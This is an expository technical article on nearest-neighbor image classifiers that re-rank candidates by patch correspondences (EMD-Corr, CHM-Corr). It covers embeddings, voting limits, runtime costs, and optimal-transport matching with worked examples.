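# Patch-correspondence re-ranking of nearest neighbors in image classification

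## How a nearest-neighbor image classifier works and what its neighbors leave unexplained

Image classification gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "ibex" or "parachute". A nearest-neighbor classifier searches a collection of labeled training images for those most similar to the new picture (the query) and gives the query the most common label among them. With patch-correspondence re-ranking, the classifier also divides the query and the most similar training images (the candidates) into small regions, or patches, finds which patches match, and re-orders the candidates by the quality of the matches before choosing a label. The system can also outline the matches on the images as an explanation for the user to inspect.

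Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) introduced two classifiers of this kind, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*. They measured the classifiers' accuracy and tested their explanations on 709 people.

Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace the idea behind nearest-neighbor classification to the *Book of Optics*, in which the 11th-century scholar Alhazen explained how people recognize objects by sight. Fix and Hodges began the statistical analysis of the method in two unpublished reports in 1951 and 1952. In 1967 Cover and Hart proved that, with unlimited training data, its error rate is at most twice the lowest rate any classifier could reach.

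Chen and Shah attribute the method's long life partly to two of its features. Its designer can decide what "near" means by choosing how to represent the data and measure distance. The method also provides evidence for its predictions, since anyone can look up the neighbors that produced them.

### From a picture to a list of numbers

Raw pixels are a poor basis for comparing images because shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes almost every number in it but not its subject. Image classifiers therefore compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network produces for an image or a part of one. Nguyen and colleagues used ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that Microsoft researchers published in 2016. Each convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Over successive layers, the grid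 of positions gets coarser and the number of values at each position grows.

ResNet-50 starts from a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Its last convolutional stage outputs a grid of 7 by 7 cells with 2,048 numbers in each. Each cell is a patch, covering 32 by 32 pixels of the original, and its 2,048 numbers are the patch embedding. (The numbers also depend on pixels outside the cell, because the earlier layers mix information from neighboring positions. A patch embedding describes a region in its surroundings, which is different from what the network would output for the same square cut out and shown alone.)

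To get one embedding for the whole picture, the network averages the 49 patch embeddings. If $q_1, \ldots, q_{49}$ are the patch embeddings of a query $Q$, its image embedding is

$$f(Q) = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} q_i$$

which is again a list of 2,048 numbers. The standard ResNet-50 classifier passes this list through one last layer that computes a score for every class. The nearest-neighbor version discards that layer and works with the list directly.

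### Cosine distance and the vote

The classifier computes the same kind of embedding for every training image $G$ and measures how far each lies from the query by the cosine distance:

$$D(Q, G) = 1 - \frac{\langle f(Q), f(G) \rangle}{\|f(Q)\|\,\|f(G)\|}$$

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Multiplying every entry in one list by the same positive number doesn't change the distance.

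The k-nearest-neighbor classifier, or kNN, sorts all the training images by this distance, takes the first $k$, and predicts the commonest label among them. With labels $y_1, \ldots, y_k$, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if neighbor $i$ has label $y$ and 0 otherwise. Nguyen and colleagues tried 10, 20, 50 and 100 neighbors and kept 20, which gave the best accuracy. The share of the 20 votes that go to the winning label doubles as a confidence score, so 12 votes out of 20 appear to the user as 60%.

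Most of the experiments use two collections of images. The 2012 version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, ranging from animals to household objects, and 50,000 validation photographs used for testing. CUB-200-2011 (CUB) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 5,994 for training and 5,794 for testing. CUB is harder for most people because they need to know more about birds to distinguish similar species, such as two flycatchers, than they need to know to distinguish ImageNet classes such as goats and parachutes.

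Replacing ResNet-50's last layer with a vote lowers accuracy only slightly on these ordinary tests. On ImageNet, the network alone labeled 76.13% of the validation images correctly and kNN labeled 74.77%. On CUB, the network scored 85.83% and kNN 85.46%. Newer networks do far better on ImageNet, so these numbers are useful for comparing methods that share one network but are a poor guide to the accuracy image classifiers can now reach.

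The choice of embedding matters much more than the vote. For the CUB result above, Nguyen and colleagues took their embeddings from a ResNet-50 trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of plant and animal photographs. When they used the ImageNet network instead, with the same distance formula and the same bird photographs to search, kNN accuracy on CUB fell from 85.46% to 54.72%. An embedding that separates goats from parachutes does not necessarily separate one sparrow species from another. This illustrates Chen and Shah's point about "near", that the network mostly determines what counts as similar before the search begins.

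### An ibex among the parachutes

Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which kNN mislabels a photograph of an ibex, a wild mountain goat, as "parachute". The photograph has clouds and blue sky behind the ibex, and the neighbors kNN retrieves are parachute scenes that also have clouds and blue sky.

The averaging step makes this kind of error easy to understand. Write $g_1, \ldots, g_{49}$ for the patch embeddings of a training image. Because each image embedding is an average over patches, the dot product in the distance formula is also an average, taken over every possible pair of patches:

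$$\langle f(Q), f(G) \rangle = \frac{1}{49^2}\sum_{i=1}^{49}\sum_{j=1}^{49} \langle q_i, g_j \rangle$$

The sum covers all 2,401 pairs of patches, 49 from each photograph, with no preference for pairs that involve the animal. Suppose sky fills 40 of the 49 patches in the ibex photograph and 40 in a parachute photograph. Then 1,600 of the pairs, about two thirds, compare sky with sky. If an ibex fills the other nine patches, and another ibex fills nine patches of a different photograph, only 81 pairs between those two photographs, a little over 3%, compare ibex with ibex. These counts exaggerate the imbalance, since a trained network usually produces larger numbers for objects than for plain backgrounds, and larger numbers contribute more to the sum. Still, a large background can contribute more than a small animal.

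The neighbors show which training images drove the prediction, but not which parts of those images did. A user who sees the label "parachute" and five photographs of parachutes may guess that the sky was the reason, but the same photographs would also fit a network that responds to a small dark shape against a bright background, or to the way the pictures are framed. Each guess leads the user to expect something different from the next picture. If the sky was the problem, the network should not mistake an ibex in front of a cliff for a parachute, but it still might if the cause was the animal's small, dark outline. Nguyen and colleagues make this complaint about whole-image examples in general, saying they can confuse users who cannot tell which parts mattered. Their own diagnosis of the ibex error also rests on how the photographs look. Repainting the sky and running the search again would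 test it properly.

Chen and Shah recommend looking at the neighbors of misclassified examples to find out what is wrong with an embedding or a distance. The advice is sound, but in the ibex case an engineer who follows it can only suspect what is wrong.

### The two-stage design

EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr keep the kNN search and put a patch comparison between the search and the vote. For each query, the system goes through these steps:

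1. It ranks all the training images by the cosine distance between image embeddings and keeps the nearest 50. This is the shortlist.
2. It compares the patches of the query with the patches of each shortlisted image and selects five correspondences, that is, five pairs of patches that it treats as matching.
3. It combines the similarities of those five pairs into one score per image and sorts the shortlist by that score. This is the re-ranking.
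4. The top 20 images of the new order vote, as in kNN.
5. The screen shows up to five of the voting images that carry the winning label, with the matched patches marked on them.

The two classifiers differ in the second step. EMD-Corr measures the similarity of all 2,401 pairs of patches, then decides how much each pair counts using optimal transport, which moves one set of weights onto another over the least total distance. CHM-Corr first uses a separately trained network, Convolutional Hough Matching, to pick a partner for each of the 49 query patches, then measures how similar the partners are.

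CHM-Corr labels the ibex photograph correctly. It matches the query to other ibex photographs mostly through patches on the animal, and the sky does not count toward the score. The re-ranking still depends on step 1, because it could only promote ibex photographs that the whole-image search had already placed among the nearest 50.

### Where the design comes from

Engineers had been searching images in two stages for almost twenty years before these classifiers, first with a fast ranking and then with a careful check of matching regions. *Video Google* (Sivic and Zisserman, 2003) describes a search engine for objects in feature films. A user outlines an object in one frame, such as a poster, and the system looks for other frames that contain it. The system detects distinctive regions in every frame, typically about 1,600, and describes each by 128 numbers. It then replaces each description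 with the nearest of about 16,000 typical ones, which the paper calls visual words. Each frame becomes a list of word frequencies, like a text document, and the first ranking compares these lists by cosine similarity.

Word frequencies don't record where in the frame the words occur, so a second stage checks the layout. For each matched region, the system takes the 15 regions nearest to it and counts how many also have a match in the corresponding part of the other frame. Each one adds a vote for that other frame. The system discards matches whose count is zero and ranks the retrieved frames by their votes. Sivic and Zisserman's figures show the remaining matches drawn on the retrieved frames, similar to what a CHM-Corr user sees.

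Four years later, Philbin, Chum and colleagues applied the design to photographs of Oxford landmarks in *Object retrieval with large vocabularies and fast spatial matching* (2007). After a fast first ranking, their system took up to 1,000 of the top images and, for each one, looked for a geometric transformation (a shift, stretch or slant) that mapped the outlined building onto the retrieved photograph. An image passed if at least four matched regions agreed with the transformation. Philbin and colleagues scored the results by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the correct images come earlier in the list. The check raised the score from 0.618 to 0.647 on about 5,000 photographs, and from 0.393 to 0.465 with more than a million unrelated photographs mixed in.

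The size of the gain also depended on how good the first ranking was. With a coarse vocabulary of 20,000 visual words, re-ranking the top 800 images raised the score from 0.385 to 0.560. With a million words, the first ranking scored 0.618, and the same re-ranking raised that only to 0.664. If patch-matching classifiers behave the same way, they will gain less from re-ranking as embeddings improve.

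Matching is easier in landmark search than in classification. Two photographs of the Radcliffe Camera show the same rigid building, so a single transformation can align them. Photographs of two different ibexes can't be aligned this way because the animals and their poses differ, so a classifier needs a looser rule for what counts as a match.

Boiman, Shechtman and Irani (2008) brought local matching into classification with a rule called naive-Bayes nearest neighbor, described in *In Defense of Nearest-Neighbor Based Image Classification*. They argued that nearest-neighbor classifiers had lagged behind trained ones because they rounded local descriptions to visual words, which throws away detail, and measured the distance from the query to single images, when the distance to a whole class would serve better.

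McCann and Lowe (2011), in *Local Naive Bayes Nearest Neighbor for Image Classification*, set out the derivation step by step. Let $d_1, \ldots, d_n$ be the local descriptions found in a query, and let all classes be equally likely beforehand. The best guess is the class $C$ under which the query is most probable. If the descriptions are independent of one another given the class, that probability is a product, and its logarithm is the sum of the terms $\log p(d_i \mid C)$. Each $p(d_i \mid C)$ is unknown, so the method estimates it from the training description in class $C$ that lies closest to $d_i$, written $\mathrm{NN}_C(d_i)$, using a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve that falls off with distance. The logarithm turns the curve into a squared distance, and the rule becomes

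$$\hat{C} = \arg\min_{C} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \| d_i - \mathrm{NN}_C(d_i) \|^2$$

For each class, the classifier matches every description in the query to the closest description anywhere in that class and adds up the squared distances. It then chooses the class with the smallest total, with no training phase.

The independence assumption is false for images, where neighboring regions tend to resemble one another. McCann and Lowe also call it unrealistic, but they defend the rule by citing earlier work showing that a classifier built on the assumption can still choose the right class even when its probabilities are wrong. Speed was the larger practical problem, because the method needs a separate search in every class. Their version puts all the descriptions into one index and updates only the classes that turn up among the ten or so nearest to each $d_i$. On a set of 256 classes, it was 100 times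 faster than the original and more accurate, though less accurate than the best trained methods of its day. *When Naïve Bayes Nearest Neighbours Meet Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) later combined the approach with neural-network features in place of hand-designed descriptions.

Like naive-Bayes nearest neighbor, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr use fine-grained matching, but they compare the query with one image at a time instead of with whole classes. Boiman and colleagues had named image-to-image comparison as a source of weakness, but it places all five matches on one photograph, where a user can quickly see them together. With class-level comparison, the query's horn may find its closest match in one photograph and its hoof in another, which scatters the evidence over the training set.

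Nguyen and colleagues describe their classifiers as explaining first and predicting afterwards, in contrast to post-hoc methods, which explain a decision already made and may misrepresent how it was made. If this description is right, the matches are faithful, meaning that they show what the computation used and that changing them would change the prediction. But whole-image similarity, the measure that put the ibex among the parachutes, still selects the shortlist, and the marked patches don't show its influence. The matches are easy to view, but it is unclear whether they are the real reasons for the label.

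Nguyen and colleagues also claim better accuracy on shifted data, meaning test images that differ systematically from the training images, such as sketches or photographs that an attacker has altered. Their gains over ResNet-50 on these images range from about one to almost five percentage points. It is still unclear how much of that gain comes from matching patches and whether it holds with stronger networks.

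## Shortlist, vote and cost of the two-stage design

EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr search with whole images first because comparing patches takes much longer. Nguyen and colleagues timed each step on 1,000 random queries and averaged five runs. They used one NVIDIA V100 GPU, except for the indexed search, which ran on a CPU with FAISS, a fast nearest-neighbor search library.

| Step | ImageNet, seconds per 1,000 queries | CUB, seconds per 1,000 queries |
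|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 9 | 9 |
| kNN, indexed search | 17 | 10 |
| kNN, plain search on the GPU | 1,112 | 24 |
| EMD-Corr, re-ranking only | 2,219 | 1,928 |
| CHM-Corr, re-ranking only | 10,643 | 6,921 |

For one ImageNet query, kNN takes about 17 milliseconds. Re-ranking adds 2.2 seconds with EMD-Corr and 10.6 seconds with CHM-Corr. The kNN search slows down as the training set grows, but re-ranking always processes 50 candidates, so EMD-Corr took almost as long on CUB's 5,994 training images as on ImageNet's 1.28 million.

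Averaged over the 50 candidates, EMD-Corr takes about 44 milliseconds per pair of images and CHM-Corr about 213. At those rates, comparing one query with every ImageNet training image would take EMD-Corr about 16 hours and CHM-Corr more than three days.

Memory is a smaller obstacle for the whole-image search than for the patches. Nguyen and colleagues computed the embeddings of all the ImageNet training images in less than 90 minutes on a newer GPU. These embeddings take up 9.8 GB, and memory use peaked at about 31 GB during the search. Storing all 49 patch embeddings of each image instead of their average would take 49 times as much space, roughly 480 GB.

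### The ceiling

Re-ranking can promote only images on the shortlist, so the shortlist limits accuracy. Researchers can calculate this limit by assuming perfect re-ranking.

Phan and Nguyen (2021), in *DeepFace-EMD*, measured it for a face identification system with the same two stages, where the second uses optimal transport between patches. Their gallery (the collection to search) was the 13,233 photographs of Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard face dataset. They made the queries by cropping each photograph to 70% of its size and enlarging the crop. The system names the person in the top-ranked photograph, so one correct photograph among the candidates is enough.

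Whole-image search alone was correct for 87.35% of the cropped queries. The right person was among the top 100 candidates for 98.71% of them, which is the ceiling for re-ranking that shortlist. The best re-ranking reached 96.26%. On uncropped faces, search alone scored 98.48% and the ceiling was 99.88%, so a perfect second stage could have added only 1.4 points. The gallery contained the uncropped original of each cropped query, which probably made the ceiling for cropped queries higher than it would be with new photographs of the same people.

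### Votes and confidence

The ceiling is harder to reach when 20 images vote, because one correct candidate is no longer enough. Here are two invented ibex photographs, each with a shortlist of 50 images from the ImageNet classes parachute, ibex and alp (a mountain).

| | Parachute | Ibex | Alp | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A, shortlist of 50 | 24 | 20 | 6 | |
| A, top 20 before re-ranking | 12 | 6 | 2 | parachute, 60% |
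| A, top 20 after re-ranking | 5 | 13 | 2 | ibex, 65% |
| Photograph B, shortlist of 50 | 41 | 4 | 5 | |
| B, top 20 before re-ranking | 17 | 1 | 2 | parachute, 85% |
| B, top 20 after the best possible re-ranking | 11 | 4 | 5 | parachute, 55% |

For photograph A, the patch comparison moves seven more ibexes into the top 20, which changes the label. For photograph B, even if it ranked all four ibexes first and all five mountains next, parachutes would still fill the remaining 11 places.

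The arithmetic is general. Re-ranking chooses which 30 of the 50 images to drop, so a class with $c$ images in the shortlist receives $v$ votes, where

$$\max(0,\; c - 30) \;\le\; v \;\le\; \min(c,\; 20)$$

A class with 41 or more images in the shortlist gets at least 11 votes, a majority, however well the patches match. A correct class facing a single rival needs at least 11 of the 50 shortlisted images to win outright, but it can win with fewer if the wrong candidates are spread over several classes.

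The confidence score is the winner's share of the votes, so a label that wins with 2 of the 20 appears as 10%, and the user sees only two neighbors. For two votes to win, no other label can have more, so the 20 voters must come from at least ten classes. The score moves in steps of five points and does not depend on how similar the voters are to the query, so 20 poor matches from one class produce 100%. Nguyen and colleagues displayed it as a percentage to match ResNet-50's confidence, but that is a probability computed by the network's last layer, so the two percentages measure different things.

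The order within the top 20 affects which photographs the user sees, but not the label or the score unless it is used to break ties. If the shortlist held only 20 images, all of them would vote and re-ranking could never change the prediction. A longer shortlist gives the patch comparison more influence. Nguyen and colleagues tried shortlists of 50, 100 and 200 images, with 20 voters, and 50 worked best. A longer shortlist can't lower the best accuracy that re-ranking could reach, so the patch matching must have promoted wrong images from among the extra candidates. Phan and Nguyen tried 100, 200 and 300 candidates for faces and found little difference.

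### Matching patches across the whole gallery

A gallery of 13,233 faces is small enough to search without a shortlist. Phan and Nguyen ranked all of it by patch matching for each cropped query. In their main comparison, this took 729 seconds for the full set of queries, about 12 times as long as the 61 seconds for the two-stage version. It was also much less accurate, ranking the right person first for 55.53% of queries, compared with 96.10% for the two-stage version.

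These figures come from a weighting that counts a patch more heavily the more it resembles the other photograph as a whole. When every patch counted equally, whole-gallery matching took only about four times as long as the two-stage design (260 seconds against 62) and ranked the right person first more often (98.62% of queries against 96.26%). It still had lower R-precision (76.19% against 78.08%), which is the share of correct photographs among the top $R$ results when the gallery contains $R$ correct ones. Phan and Nguyen write that whole-gallery matching was less accurate under every weighting. That is true of R-precision and of uncropped faces, but the results in their appendix contradict it for the top result on cropped faces.

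Besides using a shortlist, the two-stage system ranked candidates by a mixture of 70% patch distance and 30% whole-image distance, while the whole-gallery system used patch distance alone. Accuracy on cropped faces rose steadily as Phan and Nguyen increased the share of patch distance, so the mixture probably explains part of the gap. On uncropped faces, patch distance alone was the worst setting they tried. Presumably, some faces match well in parts but poorly overall, and a whole-image comparison helps exclude them.

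The timings are a poor guide to larger collections. Whole-gallery matching makes 132 times as many comparisons as re-ranking 100 candidates but took only 4 to 12 times as long, so most of the two-stage system's one-minute runtime was probably work that both versions do. ImageNet's training set is almost 100 times larger than this gallery, and at that size comparisons would take up most of the runtime of whole-gallery matching.

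### Cheaper re-ranking in image retrieval

Re-ranking 50 images by local matches no longer has to take seconds. *ILIAS* (2025), a benchmark for finding photographs of one particular object in a very large collection, reports re-ranking the top 1,000 images in 0.6 seconds per query, with 100 local descriptions per image and about 150 GB of memory. That is 0.6 milliseconds per candidate, against 44 for EMD-Corr, although the hardware and the matching method differ. Removing the limits on time and memory raised the mean average precision from 35.6 to 38.8 on a scale of 100, but re-ranking then took 20 seconds per query and used almost 900 GB.

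The shortlist was the larger problem in these experiments. With embeddings from DINOv2, a network that Meta trained on images without labels, the whole-image ranking scored 15.3. A re-ranking method called AMES raised that to 21.8, about a third of the possible gain. Even a perfect re-ranking would have scored only 34.0, because too many of the right photographs were missing from the shortlist. A classifier's shortlist should miss fewer of the right images, because finding any ibex is easier than finding one particular object among millions of images.

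Aiger, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Global-to-Local or Local-to-Global?*, reverse the order of the stages. Their system first searches the whole collection with recent, fast methods for local features, which finds partial matches that whole-image search often misses. It then re-ranks the results with whole-image embeddings, computed on the spot so that the distances between them reflect the local similarities from the search. The system set new records on two standard landmark collections, Revisited Oxford and Paris. In classification, the same order would help with an image whose animal fills nine of 49 patches, because the background could no longer exclude the image before its patches are compared. Landmarks are an easier case for local search, though, because the same building appears in every correct photograph.

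### Plain kNN with current embeddings

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the patch comparison added almost nothing to kNN in 2022. EMD-Corr raised accuracy from 74.77% to 74.93%, and CHM-Corr lowered it to 74.40%. Replacing the network makes a far bigger difference. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2025) tested recent networks on the same photographs, using plain kNN without re-ranking. DINOv2 reached 83.31%, and SigLIP 2, which Google trained on images and text together, reached 86.61%. EfficientNetV2, which was trained directly on labeled images, scored 85.56%. EVA-02, the best network of that kind in the comparison, scored 90.05%.

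In the 2007 landmark searches, re-ranking helped less when the first ranking was better, and the 2022 bird results fit that pattern. On CUB, EMD-Corr scored 60.29% with embeddings from the ImageNet network, 5.57 points above kNN. With the better-suited iNaturalist embeddings, it scored 84.98%, about half a point below kNN.

Current embeddings also work best with fewer voters. Volkov and colleagues found that every network scored highest with 7 to 11 neighbors, though accuracy changes little near the optimum. SigLIP 2 scored 86.61% with 9 neighbors and 86.26% with 21. The study chose the best number on the same photographs it used for scoring, which slightly inflates the results. Training set size matters more than the number of neighbors. SigLIP 2 scored 73.42% with 10 training images per class and 82.59% with 100.

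Many researchers no longer give each neighbor an equal vote. *Growing to See* (2026) follows the procedure that Meta's researchers used for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, in which a neighbor's vote grows exponentially with its similarity to the query. A neighbor with a cosine similarity of 0.8 counts about four times as much as one with 0.7. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2024) compared this rule with a plain count on DINOv2 embeddings and found it only 0.4 points more accurate, at 83.6% against 83.2%. The paper also proposed weighting the neighbor in position $i$ by $1/(2+i)$, which gives the first neighbor about seven times the vote of the twentieth and matched the exponential rule's accuracy. With either weighting, re-ordering the top 20 could change the label even if the same 20 images remain. The plain count is easier for users to check,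 because they only have to count, for example, 12 parachutes among 20 images.

A second stage could still improve the results. Volkov and colleagues calculated that SigLIP 2 would score 91.38% if someone who knew the correct labels chose the best number of neighbors for each photograph. For nearly 5% of photographs, the right label wins at some cutoffs but loses at the usual one, so reordering the neighbors could correct the result. Other errors come from the labels. Volkov and colleagues cite estimates that about 20% of ImageNet's labels have some problem. The class "ram", for example, contains both domestic rams and wild bighorn sheep, although bighorns have a class of their own. Even if a patch matcher finds a perfect bighorn match for a bighorn query, the vote is wrong if that photograph is labeled "ram".

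Geirhos and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that reads both images and text, as the second stage. They gave it the query and its 50 nearest neighbors with their labels, and asked it for the query's label. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, from 83.5% for kNN on the same DINOv2 embeddings. Gemini scored 69.6% without the neighbors, so the shortlist, which was the same length as EMD-Corr's, added 18.9 points. Such a model can also name a class it learned in training even if no neighbor belongs to it. But it doesn't have to match patches, so a user would again have to look at whole neighbors and guess which parts mattered.

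## Matching patches by optimal transport

EMD-Corr matches patches by moving weight from the query image's patches to the neighbor's. Each patch has an importance weight, which is how much the patch counts in the comparison and sets the amount it must send or receive. Optimal transport finds the way to move all the weight that minimizes the total of each amount moved times the cosine distance between the two patch embeddings. This favors moving weight between patches that look alike.

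Let $u_1, \ldots, u_{49}$ be the weights of the query patches and $v_1, \ldots, v_{49}$ those of the neighbor patches, where each list sums to 1. Let $d_{ij}$ be the cosine distance between query patch $i$ and neighbor patch $j$.

A transport plan is a table of 49 by 49 flows, where $f_{ij}$ is the weight that moves from query patch $i$ to neighbor patch $j$. The Earth Mover's Distance (EMD) is the cost of the cheapest plan:

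$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{f_{ij} \ge 0} \sum_{i=1}^{49}\sum_{j=1}^{49} d_{ij} f_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j} f_{ij} = u_i, \quad \sum_{i} f_{ij} = v_j$$

The entries in row $i$ are the weights sent from query patch $i$ to each neighbor patch, so they must add up to $u_i$. Likewise, the entries in column $j$ are the weights that neighbor patch $j$ receives from each query patch, so they must add up to $v_j$.

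The flows add up to 1, so the EMD is a weighted average of patch distances. A system can also add up similarities, $\sum (1 - d_{ij}) f_{ij}$, which equals $1 - \mathrm{EMD}$ for the same plan. Ranking images by lowest EMD or by highest total similarity gives the same order, as long as the sum covers every pair.

### A plan for two patches

Suppose each photograph has only two patches, one with an ibex's head and one with background. The query's head has weight 0.7 and its background 0.3. The neighbor's head has weight 0.6 and its background 0.4. These are the distances:

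| | Neighbor's head (0.6) | Neighbor's background (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Query's head (0.7) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Query's background (0.3) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The cheapest shipment is from head to head, but the neighbor's head can take only 0.6. The query's background sends its whole 0.3 to the neighbor's background. That leaves 0.1 of the query's head, and the only space left is in the neighbor's background, at a distance of 0.9. The total cost is

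$$0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.21$$

No other plan has a lower cost. If $x$ is the flow from head to head, the row and column sums fix the other three flows, and the total cost is $1.05 - 1.4x$. The cost falls as $x$ grows, so it is lowest when $x$ reaches its maximum of 0.6.

The forced shipment moves a tenth of the weight but adds 0.09 to the cost, which is 43% of the total. Both photographs show an ibex, and the heads and backgrounds match. The cost is higher only because the head has slightly more weight in one photograph than in the other.

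### Sinkhorn's iteration

Finding the exact plan is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, noted that the cost of solving it becomes prohibitive when each side has more than a few hundred entries. He proposed a slightly different problem that a computer can solve several orders of magnitude faster. It adds a term that makes spread-out flows cheaper:

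$$\min_{f} \; \sum_{i,j} d_{ij} f_{ij} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} f_{ij} (\log f_{ij} - 1)$$

The row and column constraints stay the same, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the smoothing. The solution always has a simple form: it is the table $e^{-d_{ij}/\lambda}$ with each row and each column multiplied by some number. As *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020) explains, the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm finds those numbers by rescaling the rows and columns in turn until they match the required sums. For the two-patch example with $\lambda = 0.5$, it works like this:

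1. Turn each distance into a starting value, $e^{-d/0.5}$. Small distances give large values, so head to head starts at 0.819 and head to background at 0.165.
2. Multiply each row by whatever makes it add up to the query weight. The first row adds up to 0.984 and should add up to 0.7, so both its entries shrink by the factor 0.711.
3. Multiply each column by whatever makes it add up to the neighbor weight.
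4. Step 3 has disturbed the rows, which now add up to 0.671 and 0.329 instead of 0.7 and 0.3. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the sums stop changing.

| | Head to head | Head to background | Background to head | Background to background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.819 | 0.165 | 0.202 | 0.670 |
| After the first row step | 0.582 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.231 |
| After the first column step | 0.536 | 0.135 | 0.064 | 0.265 |
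| Final smoothed plan | 0.547 | 0.153 | 0.053 | 0.247 |
| Exact plan | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |

The smoothed plan sends some weight between every pair of patches, including 0.053 from the query's background to the neighbor's head, where the exact plan sends none. Its shipping cost is 0.285 instead of 0.21. As $\lambda$ grows, the distances matter less, and each flow approaches the product of its two weights. A small $\lambda$ keeps the plan close to the exact one. *Towards Interpretable Deep Metric Learning with Structural Matching* (2021), which describes an image retrieval method called DIML, sets $\lambda$ to 0.05 in its supplement. At that value, the smoothed plan for the two-patch example is practically identical to the exact one.

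Smoothing matters more when many patches look alike. Suppose all 49 patches have equal weight, and 40 in each photograph show the same plain sky. An exact solver can pair the patches one to one, giving 49 equal flows of about 0.02, so no five are larger than the rest. Sinkhorn's iteration spreads each sky patch's weight over all 40 sky patches in the other photograph, so each of those flows is only about 0.0005. A horn patch with a single close match keeps nearly all of its 0.02 in one flow. A system that displays the largest flows would therefore favor distinctive regions over repetitive ones, even with equal weights. This helps when the object is distinctive and the background is not, but Sinkhorn's iteration would also spread out the flow from a repetitive object, such as a large area of fur.

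Nguyen and colleagues state in their appendix that EMD-Corr uses 100 iterations, but they don't give the smoothing strength. They say their code follows DIML's with a few exceptions, so 0.05 is likely.

### When a patch has no counterpart

The forced shipment in the two-patch example gets larger when something hides part of the object. Suppose a branch covers most of the query's head, leaving the head with weight 0.3 and the branch with 0.7, while the neighbor's head still has weight 0.6. At least half of the neighbor's head must then receive its weight from the branch. The classifier counts this as a difference between the two animals, although the hidden part of the head might have matched perfectly.

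The general definition of the EMD, which Phan and Nguyen start from, allows for missing parts because a patch may send or receive less than its full weight. The total flow only has to equal the smaller of the two photographs' total weights, so if one totals 1 and the other 0.9, a tenth of the first photograph's weight need not move. But Phan and Nguyen then scale both totals to 1, as earlier patch-matching methods did, so all the weight has to move. In their discussion, they suggest that unequal totals may help with hidden faces.

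The EMD can't be a metric without equal totals, which is one argument for using them, but equal totals don't make this version a metric. Phan and Nguyen point out that the distance between patches must also be a metric, and cosine distance isn't one. A metric must obey the triangle inequality, under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Under cosine distance, two embeddings at right angles are 1 apart, but an embedding halfway between them is only 0.29 from each.

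Partial transport moves only a fixed share of the weight. With a share of 0.9, the best plan for the first two-patch example no longer moves weight from head to background, and the total cost falls from 0.21 to 0.12. Unbalanced transport instead adds a penalty for weight that is not moved. If the penalty is 0.3 per unit on each side, leaving one unit unmatched on both sides adds 0.6. This is less than the unit cost of 0.9 for moving weight from head to background, but more than the unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2 for the other moves. The plan therefore leaves the same tenth of the weight unmoved, at a total cost of $0.12 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.18$.

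Either change could bring back the parachute error. In the earlier example, sky fills 40 of the 49 patches in both the ibex query and a parachute photograph. If every patch has equal weight and partial transport has to move only 80% of the total, it can match sky with sky, leave the ibex unmatched, and report an almost perfect match. Balanced transport also has to match the nine ibex patches, and if it matches them to the parachute, the large distances count against the photograph. Requiring all the weight to move penalizes a hidden head as well as a missing animal, and the distances alone can't show which has happened.

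Importance weights provide some of the flexibility of partial transport. The usual scheme gives less weight to a patch that doesn't resemble the other photograph as a whole. For example, Phan and Nguyen found that when the person in the query photograph wore a mask, this scheme often gave the visible mouth in the gallery photograph almost no weight, so the transport plan had to match very little of the mouth to patches in the query.

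### From color search to bird photographs

Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas introduced the EMD to image search in *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval* (2000). According to *DeepEMD* (Zhang, Cai et al., 2020), the early system grouped an image's pixels by color and weighted each group by its size, so a mostly blue photograph could match other mostly blue photographs. Weighting by size makes sense for finding similar colors but works badly for finding objects, because the background often covers more of the picture than the object does.

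DeepEMD replaced the color groups with patch embeddings and applied the EMD to few-shot classification, in which a system must recognize new classes from one or a few labeled images each. Zhang and colleagues also trained the network through the matching. For each training example, the system found the exact plan and calculated how a small change in the embeddings would change it. Training could then adjust the network so that images of the same class matched better.

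Zhang and colleagues tested DeepEMD on 84-by-84-pixel images from miniImageNet, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. A 12-layer network turned each image into a 5-by-5 grid of patches. Given one labeled image for each of five new classes, DeepEMD chose the right class 65.91% of the time, while the best whole-image method in the comparison scored 63.08%. When they trained the network as an ordinary classifier and used the EMD only for the final comparison, the score was 61.13%, so training through the matching added almost five points. EMD-Corr and DeepFace-EMD skip this training and use the patch embeddings of existing networks unchanged.

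When a class has several labeled images, DeepEMD learns a set of vectors to represent the class and compares the query with those. This is convenient for classification but makes the matches harder to explain, because the vectors do not correspond to any photograph that a user could look at.

Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2021) developed DIML for metric learning, which trains embeddings so that the distance between two images reflects how similar they are. They mainly wanted to explain similarity, and the sum $\sum s_{ij} f_{ij}$, where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of two patches, breaks down into a contribution from each pair of patches. They used Sinkhorn's iteration instead of an exact solver and added the two-stage search that EMD-Corr later adopted. DIML works with existing networks and can also be used in training them.

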